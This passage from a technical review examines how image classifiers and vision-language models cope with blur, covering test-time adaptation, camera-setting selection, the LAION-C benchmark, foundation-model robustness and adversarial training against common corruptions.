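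Mixed corruptions cause a different problem. Blur weakens a channel that responds to fine edges and noise can strengthen it, so statistics averaged over both suit neither. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, had 57.3% error without adaptation. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) reports that batches of 64 are large enough for one type of shift but too small for a mixture. Larger batches improve the statistics but allow fewer updates for the same number of images.

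A skewed mix of classes can also distort the statistics. If a wildlife camera photographs a herd of deer for an hour, the means and variances reflect the deer as much as the camera's focus. *STAG* (2024) adds that a stream dominated by a few classes can reinforce the network's mistakes and destabilise entropy-based updates.

The worst outcome is collapse, in which the network gives every image the same label. Collapse can fully minimise TENT's objective, since a network that always predicts the same label with complete certainty has zero entropy. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation makes collapse less likely but does not prevent it. Niu and colleagues observed that the updates often became very large just before a collapse and then shrank rapidly, which suggests that a few unusual images can trigger it.

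Several successors to TENT therefore adapt only to selected images. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, credits EATA with the finding that adapting to high-entropy images can hurt accuracy. EATA updates the network only on images whose entropy is below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, also filters out high-entropy images, then looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. Strong blur raises the entropy of most images, however, so a fixed threshold could leave these methods with few images to adapt to when adaptation is most needed.

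SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR by Niu and colleagues, keeps a running average of the network's internal features for each predicted class. It penalises the network when these averages become redundant or start to favour one class. On a stream with imbalanced classes, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation by 21.9% compared with SAR.

Adaptation can also start well and fail later. *RDumb* (2023) found that early gains were followed by collapse on long streams, and proposed resetting the network to its original state at regular intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. It also finds long-run failure on shifts other than corruptions, and in newer methods that learn from a slowly changing copy of the network, even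 though this design should in theory prevent it. Long-term stability therefore remains a weakness in 2026, and a good result on a short test is little evidence that a method will keep working on a camera that runs for months.

### Adapting CLIP-type models

The transformer versions of CLIP have no batch-normalisation statistics to recompute, so newer methods use other approaches. Some make several altered copies of an image and combine the predictions. Others also make copies, but adjust the text descriptions of the classes so that the average prediction across the copies is confident. Both approaches need only one image at a time.

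*Mint* (2025) is designed for common corruptions and small batches. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 36.08% averaged over all ImageNet-C corruptions, which is 11.56 points above unadapted CLIP and 5.35 points above the best competing method. The adapted model still misclassifies most of the images. On four other ImageNet variants, including sketches and unusually difficult photographs, the average gain over unadapted CLIP was only 3.59 points, so the method seems to help more with artificial corruptions than with other shifts.

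### Choosing the camera settings

Deblurring and adaptation both work with whatever the camera recorded. A system that controls the camera can take another picture, which may contain information that the first one lost. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, present a method called Lens that does this in three steps:

1. Photograph the scene with several combinations of sensor sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture.
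2. Run the classifier on every photograph.
3. Keep the photograph for which the classifier gives its top answer the highest probability.

Lens does not change the classifier, so it cannot cause collapse. Baek and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-ES, the set of pictures rephotographed from a screen, and on ImageNet-ES Diverse, a new set in which the objects do not emit light. Both sets include 27 camera settings, which combine three levels each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18. The adaptation methods used photographs taken with automatic exposure.

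| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse | Capture time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 39.2% | 13.1% | – |
| Recomputed statistics (better of two versions) | 34.2% | 20.0% | – |
| TENT | 32.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Lens, all 27 settings | 73.8% | 34.6% | 2.41 s |
| Lens, 6 random settings | 73.4% | 26.9% | 0.53 s |
| Lens, 18 fastest settings | 73.7% | 25.1% | 0.16 s |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen with hindsight | 87.9% | 52.6% | – |

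The gains are large, but the comparison favours Lens because it could choose among as many as 27 photographs, while the adaptation methods received automatic exposures that were often poor. On ImageNet-ES, even a randomly chosen setting averaged 46.6%, better than automatic exposure.

The reported capture times also look too short, because they seem to leave out the time a camera needs to change its settings and store each picture. Nine exposures of 1/4 second, nine of 1/60 and nine of 1/1000 add up to 2.41 seconds, which is the time reported for all 27.

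A classifier can do better on photographs that look too dark or too bright to people. Under three of the lighting conditions, Lens picked such images, and a robust ResNet-50 classified 63.9% to 66.5% of them correctly. The same model classified only 20% to 48.6% correctly when the photographs were taken with automatic exposure or settings suited to people.

Choosing by confidence has an obvious risk, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge. An overconfident classifier may prefer a photograph that it gets wrong. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, address this for CLIP by comparing the model's internal features with those it produces for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Each photograph i receives the score

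Sᵢ = −(1/L) Σ (‖μᵢ − μ_ref‖² + ‖σᵢ² − σ_ref²‖²), summed over the model's L layers,

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the features in each layer. The method keeps the photographs with the highest scores, makes altered copies of them, discards the copies with uncertain predictions and lets the rest vote on the label.

On ImageNet-ES, CLIP scored 48.98% with automatic exposure, 58.17% with the best method that adapted the model after capture, 82.45% with Lens and 87.85% with the new method. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the figures were 37.65%, 41.70%, 61.13% and 67.28%. With only six captures per scene, the new method scored 86.65% and 63.79% on the two test sets. Imitating different exposures in software usually lowered accuracy, which suggests that the extra photographs supplied information missing from the first. Hyung-Sin Kim is an author of both camera-control methods and both test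 sets, so an independent test would be valuable.

None of these results isolates blur. A faster shutter reduces motion blur and a narrower aperture reduces defocus, so the approach should in principle help with both. Tests on still scenes provide little evidence of this. Moving subjects are harder to handle because they can change position or leave the frame between captures. Im and colleagues recommend their method for static settings such as industrial inspection and fixed security cameras.

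### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Images needed | Access to the model | Control of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring with a known kernel | No | One | None | No |
| Enhancement trained for the classifier | Yes, in training | One | Weights, in training | No |
| Recomputed statistics | No | About 8 to 32 with similar blur (one if blended with training statistics) | Normalisation layers | No |
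| TENT | No | Batches with similar blur and varied classes | Normalisation layers and gradients | No |
| Lens | No | About 6 to 27 photographs of one scene | Output probabilities | Yes |
| Feature-based camera control | No | About 6 to 27 photographs of one scene | Internal features | Yes |

A camera over a conveyor belt has nearly constant blur, so an engineer could recompute the batch-normalisation statistics once from a varied sample of products and then freeze them, which would stop an hour of identical products from skewing them. The engineer could also measure the blur kernel and use it to deblur the images. An app that receives single photographs from strangers has no constant blur, measured kernel or varied sample to rely on. It could still use a method that adapts to one image at a time, but a classifier already trained on many kinds of blur is the safer choice.

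## Models trained on web images, and whether blur is still new to them

Existing web-scale models may already have trained on many kinds of blur, because their huge, largely unfiltered training sets include pictures that are out of focus or blurred by camera shake. These models do far better on blurred test sets than networks trained only on ImageNet. This may be generalisation, if the variety of the training data has taught them to recognise objects in ways that still work when an image is degraded. But if they do better simply because they have trained on blurred pictures, their scores measure accuracy on familiar blur.

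A model can be trained on many blurred pictures even if they make up a small share of its data. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. If 1% of those images were blurred, CLIP trained on 4 million blurred pictures, about three times the size of the ImageNet training set.

### The LAION-C test set

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older test sets can no longer distinguish between these two explanations. When ImageNet-C appeared, researchers trained networks on ImageNet alone, so a good score on blur meant that a network could handle a corruption that was rare in its training data. LAION is a family of open collections of captioned web images, and it probably contains every realistic corruption. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web.

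They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures in 16 everyday categories, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images. They also tested 19 students, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, and the best model differs from row to row.

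| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with patches of other photographs in similar colours | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slightly bent vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
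| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas in 2018 people were well ahead. The best model and the best person are within 5 points of each other on the first three distortions, and the model leads by 18 to 41 points on the other three.

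The small differences mean little. Each student judged 300 pictures for each of two distortions, so the top human score is the best of about six, while the top model score is the best of a much larger group. A score based on 300 pictures also has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The large differences are real, but they may not reflect better recognition of the object. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then classify the picture from what remains of the background. The models' mistakes also had little in common with people's, with an error consistency of at most about 0.45.

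GPT-4o averaged 54.1% across the six distortions and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, slightly above the average person's 47.0%. Both are older models, from 2024. None of the six distortions is a blur, so the comparison does not show whether people or models are better at recognising blurred objects.

### Whether LAION-C is really newer to the models than blur

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This shows that LAION contains blurred pictures, but not how many or how strong the blur is. Searching by caption also favours pictures whose blur someone thought worth mentioning, and that blur may be deliberate.

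The LAION-C paper also uses difficulty as a sign of novelty. It argues that if a model solves a test set almost perfectly, either the model generalises very well or the set is not really new to it. A second set that the same models find much harder is then probably newer to them. On a version of ImageNet-C cut down to LAION-C's 16 categories, scores levelled off near the top, while scores on LAION-C varied widely.

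This inference is weak because Li and colleagues chose the distortions to be hard. Models coped well with simpler distortions in early tests, so the researchers picked more complex ones and set the maximum strength of each so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. A familiar distortion can be very hard if it removes enough of the picture, as strong blur does. An unfamiliar distortion can also be easy. One CLIP model correctly classified 98.6% of the checkerboard images, although the checkerboard is as artificial as the other five distortions.

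Some web-scale models do poorly on blur and the other ImageNet-C corruptions. In the 2026 adaptation experiments in the previous section, unadapted CLIP averaged only about 25% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The models that do well are mostly large ones further trained on ImageNet labels, and here they had to choose among only 16 categories.

The third piece of evidence is a distance between image collections, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network turns every image into a list of features, and the distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in two collections:

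FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single feature this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Schneider and colleagues used almost the same quantity to estimate accuracy without labels. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

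The gap is more informative than the difficulty argument, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about blur:

- Li and colleagues give no distance for undistorted ImageNet pictures. ImageNet differs from LAION in its subjects as well, so if clean pictures were already at 35, the corruptions would add only 5.
- The figure of 40 covers all 15 corruptions, with no separate figure for blur.
- CLIP computes the features. If CLIP has learned to ignore blur, blurred pictures will have features close to those of sharp ones, however rare blur is in LAION.

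A distance between averages can also miss a small number of similar training images, and Mintun and colleagues found that a small number is enough to prepare a network for a corruption. Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on public software for making glitched images, so some of these images are probably online too. Their evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to web-scale models than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar LAION-C is or how familiar blur is.

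### What the scores suggest about generalisation

Web-scale models seem to keep their lead on distortions that are new to every model, which suggests that exposure during training does not fully explain it. On LAION-C, which tests such distortions, a vision transformer pretrained on LAION scored 57.3%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. However, the transformer is also much larger and more accurate on clean images.

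Two medium-sized vision transformers can be compared more closely because both score about 85.5% on clean ImageNet pictures. The one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a far smaller collection, scored 47.1%. This shows that training on web images doesn't guarantee that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. It isn't evidence that web images do harm, because the two models also differ in other ways, including the size of the tiles into which they cut the image.

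Exposure to a distortion during training can greatly improve accuracy on it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the very large LAION transformer on about 336,000 pictures with the six distortions, to check that the test images still contained enough information to classify them. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, and fell by only 0.6 points on undistorted pictures. If blurred web photographs prepare a model for blur even half as well as this fine-tuning prepared the transformer for these distortions, exposure could account for much of the improvement on blurred test sets.

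One result suggests that scores on the older test set, ImageNet-C, are still informative. Li and colleagues compared how ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both test sets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means both test sets rank about 83% of pairs in the same order.

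Li and colleagues treat this as only moderate agreement and a reason to use both test sets. But the agreement also suggests that ImageNet-C scores reflect more than exposure to ordinary corruptions, since exposure alone should hardly predict how a model copes with mosaics and stickers. Part of the agreement probably comes from clean accuracy, because a generally better model will tend to do better on both sets. Li and colleagues do not correct for that or rank the models on blur alone.

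### Removing the overlap from the training data

The most direct test of why web-trained models cope with blur would be to remove the blurred pictures from a web-scale collection, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained on an equally large random sample of the same collection. Exposure would be the main explanation if the model trained without blurred pictures did much worse on blur, and generalisation would be if the two did equally well.

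Mayilvahanan and colleagues have studied how training and test images overlap in style, such as whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M and so are not truly new to models trained on it. This evidence makes a similar overlap for blur more plausible but does not measure it.

The same experiment would be harder to do for blur. A filter can remove most drawings because they are usually easy to recognise, but blur is a matter of degree, and a sharp portrait often has a blurred background. A strict filter would discard many ordinary photographs and change the mix of subjects in the collection, while a loose one would leave in thousands of slightly blurred pictures. A cleaner design would add blur in software to known shares of a mostly sharp collection, though training several web-scale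 models would be expensive.

### CLIP and DINOv2 on blurred images

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how much blur still lowers the accuracy of two widely used models. One of them, Meta's DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Liu and colleagues applied nine alterations at a range of strengths meant to reflect ordinary image editing, then averaged the results across those strengths. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on Food101, a dataset of images of dishes in 101 classes.

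| Test images | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

In Liu and colleagues' figures, defocus blur caused the largest drop only for DINOv2 on ImageNet (4.4 points), although they write that it did so for both models. Glass blur caused a larger drop for CLIP on ImageNet, and frost caused the largest drop for both models on Food101. Defocus and glass blur were still always among the three most harmful of the nine alterations. Blur can therefore harm even a model that was trained on blurred images, although some of the loss may be unavoidable.

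DINOv2 lost less accuracy than CLIP, but the two results are not directly comparable because CLIP received no training on the test classes, while DINOv2's features went to a classifier trained on labelled examples.

To compare the models without a classifier, Liu and colleagues measured how far an alteration moves the feature vector of an image. They took several strengths k of the alteration P, and found the smallest radius r for which some centre c satisfies

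‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖ ≤ r for every k,

where f(·) is the model's feature vector, scaled to length 1. A radius of 0 means that the alteration has no effect on the features, and 1 is the worst possible value. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew.

In a comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same size and architecture, the average radius on ImageNet under defocus was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Under JPEG compression, it was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2. DINOv2 was thus more stable than CLIP under compression but less stable under defocus, which shows that robustness to one common corruption does not guarantee robustness to another.

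The CLIP results also show that models with the same exposure to blur can respond to it differently. OpenAI trained the CLIP models on the same 400 million pairs, yet the features of the transformer versions moved less than those of similar-sized ResNet versions under every alteration. The larger transformer was less stable than the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to give an image and its altered copy similar features, while keeping the features of clean images close to their original values. The method needs no labels and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Their main experiment used JPEG compression, so it remains to be tested whether the method works as well for blur.

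### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths. The main comparison covers nine of the models, which scored 85% to 91% on unaltered MMBench pictures.

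The table gives the average number of points lost on MMBench by two of the families.

| Blur and model family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Glass blur, InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Zoom blur, Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Zoom blur, InternVL3.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Motion blur, InternVL3.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |

At its lowest strength, glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, more than almost any other mild alteration, but stronger versions lowered them less. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the Gaussian blur as varying with strength, and a wider Gaussian would smooth over the jagged detail that glass blur creates by swapping pixels. This probably explains the smaller drops. If so, the models had more trouble with false detail than with missing detail, and we can infer little about ordinary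 blur from this result.

Zoom blur at the highest strength lowered individual models' scores by 9 to 16 points. This setting appears to enlarge the picture by up to 10%, which roughly matches the mildest zoom blur in ImageNet-C. Defocus and Gaussian blur were not among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench, but their widths reached only 5 and 2.5 pixels, which may be mild if the pictures are large.

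Saxena and colleagues also tested sharpening, which most robustness studies leave out. They list each model's five worst alterations at each strength, and on MMBench sharpening is not in the lists for the lowest and highest strengths. Mild sharpening therefore lowered no model's score by more than about 3 points. Strong sharpening could still have done considerable harm, because the fifth-worst alteration at the highest strength lowered scores by 6 to 13 points, depending on the model.

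These losses are in question answering, not classification. Some questions involve reading text in the picture or comparing small features, so blur may remove the answer even if the main object is still easy to name. The models are also of moderate size, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Phones and cameras often run smaller or compressed models. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2 on 100 images that both had handled correctly. When the images were blurred with a 5 × 5 Gaussian kernel (σ = 2), each model's accuracy fell to 97%, and the 95% interval for the drop was 0 to 7 percentage points.

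The blur was milder than its nominal σ suggests, because a kernel 5 pixels wide cuts off the tails of the Gaussian and leaves an effective σ of about 1.3. On the same images, an uncompressed version of the larger model lost nothing and a 3-billion-parameter version lost 4 points. With 100 images, these results are at most a hint that compression or a smaller size makes a model more sensitive to blur.

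Erol also found a problem with using low confidence as a warning of blur. On 2,000 questions about unblurred pictures, the compressed Qwen model had an average confidence of 0.999, although only 55.6% of its answers were correct. He notes that his method of calculating confidence may exaggerate this overconfidence for short answers. A threshold on the confidence score would still be useless, because it would accept nearly every answer or reject nearly every one.

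### What a good blur score is worth

Someone who wants to use a classifier needn't care whether its accuracy on blurred images comes from exposure to blur in training or from generalisation. If web photographs contain the same kinds of blur as the pictures an app will receive, they are suitable training data for that app. The advice to train on many kinds of blur follows the same reasoning.

Web images may not prepare a model for blur in every application, however. People tend to upload their better photographs, so severe accidental blur is probably rarer online than on their cameras. Training on blurred pictures of some classes also transfers poorly to others, as Yoshihara and colleagues found. A web-scale model may therefore handle blurred dogs and cars well but do badly on blurred skin lesions or machine parts, which appear online less often. It still needs to be tested on blurred pictures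 of the classes in question.

Blur scores are much weaker evidence that a model will cope with unforeseen changes. That inference requires blur to be new to the model, but blur is probably partly familiar to a web-scale model, to a degree that depends on training images few people can inspect. The two rankings agree, which suggests that blur scores have some predictive value, but much of that may come from accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C for this purpose, and it is a good choice as long as its distortions stay rare. They ask researchers not to train on it except for analysis. Even if everyone complies, a later web collection could include copies of its images, and LAION-C would then have the same problem as ImageNet-C.

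## What adversarial training does for accuracy on blurred images

Adversarial training finds, for each training image, the small perturbation that raises the classifier's loss the most, then trains the classifier to label the perturbed image correctly. Researchers developed it to defend against attackers, but it might also help with blur if it makes a network rely less on fragile detail. In experiments on small images, it raised accuracy under ordinary blur by a few points, but only with a much smaller perturbation radius than is usual in security research.

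### The training objective

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the objective as

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, L is its loss, and the average runs over training images x with labels y. The perturbed image x + δ must also stay within the valid brightness range.

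The size ‖δ‖ is usually measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so ε = 8/255 allows every red, green and blue value to change by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under either norm, researchers call the region of allowed perturbations around the image a ball.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as a widely used benchmark for security. Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

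1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. For each pixel value, this tells how quickly the loss would rise if the value increased.
3. Move δ a short step in the direction that raises the loss. With the ℓ∞ norm, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.
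4. If δ has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose an image has two pixels with gradients of 3 and −1, the radius is 2 brightness levels under the ℓ∞ norm, and each step is 1.5 levels. The first step gives δ = (1.5, −1.5). If the gradients keep their signs, the second step gives (3, −3), which the projection cuts back to (2, −2). The network then updates its weights on the perturbed image, as in ordinary training.

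Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so Kireev and colleagues used a single step of length ε for small radii. This raised the training time for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.8 to 1.3 hours. Single-step training sometimes fails at larger radii, because the network learns to withstand single-step perturbations but not those found in several steps. The researchers therefore used ten steps for radii of 8/255 and above.

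### Why transfer to blur is not obvious

A blurred image normally lies far outside the ball used in training. Kireev and colleagues got their best ℓ2 results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by training with a radius of 0.1. Defocus blur moved those images by an average of 0.43 at severity 1 and 2.98 at severity 5, or about 4 to 30 times the radius. Motion blur moved them by 2.40 to 4.97, zoom blur by 3.04 to 5.40 and glass blur by 4.27 to 6.73.

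A perturbation of norm 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. The ball of images within this distance of the original includes only very slightly blurred versions of it. A mixture of an image and its severity-5 defocused copy typically falls outside the ball once the blurred copy makes up more than about 3% of the mixture.

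How far a corruption moves an image is a poor guide to how hard it is for a classifier. The strongest brightness change moves an image by 12.95, yet an ordinary network averaged 93.3% accuracy across the five brightness severities. It averaged 83.8% under defocus. Kireev and colleagues note that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not extend much beyond the training radius, but a distance of 2.98 does not by itself rule out a benefit from adversarial training.

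### Conflicting findings

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared three networks of the same design on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, one was trained with Gaussian noise, and the third was a public network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training and noise training both improved average accuracy. Adversarial training helped more than noise training on every kind of blur, but less on noisy images. Both did much worse than ordinary training under strong fog and reduced contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

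Rusak and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2020 with full-sized images. According to Kireev and colleagues, Rusak's team tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks from three earlier papers and found that these did no better on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks. Ford and colleagues had wanted to run such a test a year earlier, but no suitably robust ImageNet network was publicly available.

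Kireev and colleagues suspected that the radius was the problem, since earlier studies had used existing networks trained with a radius chosen for defence against attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions was about 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with ε = 1/255 and 73.8% with ε = 8/255. A larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the gain in robustness.

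The radius does not fully explain the disagreement, because at 8/255 Ford and colleagues saw an overall gain while Kireev and colleagues saw a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the different figures to the two studies' different architectures and training settings.

Image size may matter as well, since the clear gains so far come from small images. Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with pictures 224 pixels square. Even with the best radius, average accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 47.7% with the ℓ∞ norm and to 48.4% with the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 network was slightly worse than the ordinary one at severity 1 (70.1% compared with 70.9%) and better at severity 5 (27.9% compared with 25.4%). Ford and colleagues mention that Hendrycks and Dietterich also saw an improvement from adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures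 are only 64 pixels square.

### Accuracy on each kind of blur

The overall averages give little information about blur, but Kireev and colleagues also report accuracy for each corruption. The table shows how these accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over severities, change with the ℓ2 radius. A radius of 0 means ordinary training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
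| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 81.9% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

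At a radius of 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy by 3 points each on defocus and motion blur, 6 on zoom blur and 21 on glass blur. Glass blur accounts for more than 60% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other three blurs was 4.3 points. As with noise training, part of the gain on glass blur probably came from resistance to the noise-like effect of swapped pixels.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.6%, but it also reduced the accuracy lost when defocus was added from 11.3 points to 6.5. The improvement in robustness to blur is therefore larger than the raw gains in accuracy on blurred images suggest.

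At a radius of 0.5, which is common in research on ℓ2 robustness, the gain on defocus blur disappeared and the gain on motion blur fell to 1 point. At a radius of 1, the network did worse than the normally trained one on defocus, motion and zoom blur. People who download a network trained for security therefore have little reason to expect it to handle ordinary blur better.

Kireev and colleagues chose the radius by average accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which slightly weakens the claim that the blur was unseen. Choosing it on the four extra corruptions gave the same ℓ2 radius, but one of those is Gaussian blur. The choice probably made little difference, because accuracy changes slowly around a radius of 0.1.

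They also tested two variants. AdvProp trains on clean and adversarially perturbed images together, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each, and uses only the clean-image batch-normalisation layers at test time. Relaxed perceptual training, their own method, perturbs the network's internal features at several depths as well as the image. The training can therefore cover changes that are large in pixel terms but small in the features.

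| Test images (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | ℓ2 adversarial, ε = 0.1 | AdvProp | Relaxed perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 88.2% | 76.7% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 68.6% | 62.6% |

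The perceptual method gave the best average over all 15 corruptions (84.1%), but almost none of its advantage over plain ℓ2 training came from defocus, motion or zoom blur. AdvProp looks like the better choice for an outdoor camera, because it brought the same gains on those three blurs with almost no loss under fog, although it lost 8 points under reduced contrast.

None of these methods replaces AugMix. With its consistency loss, AugMix averaged 88.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 59.3% on ImageNet-100, compared with 83.4% and 48.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Adding relaxed perceptual training to AugMix raised its scores to 89.6% and 61.1%, so adversarial training may be a useful supplement.

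Adversarial training with the ℓ2 norm also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 16.6% to 10.5%, though on clean images the gap rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%. On ImageNet-100 the gap fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and with the ℓ∞ norm it grew to 12.4%. Lower confidence alone can shrink this gap. As Kireev and colleagues point out, even a useless classifier that always gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

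### The shift to low frequencies

The gains on blur and the losses under fog and low contrast are consistent with a network that relies less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. Yin and colleagues found this shift when they compared the Fourier heat maps, described earlier, of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. These maps show how much a network's error rises when a wave of each frequency is added to the image. The waves changed a typical pixel by about 12% of the brightness range, about four times the limit in standard ℓ∞ training.

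The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary one, but more sensitive to the very lowest. In a second test, Yin and colleagues added random noise of a fixed norm within a chosen frequency band. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did much better when the noise contained only high frequencies.

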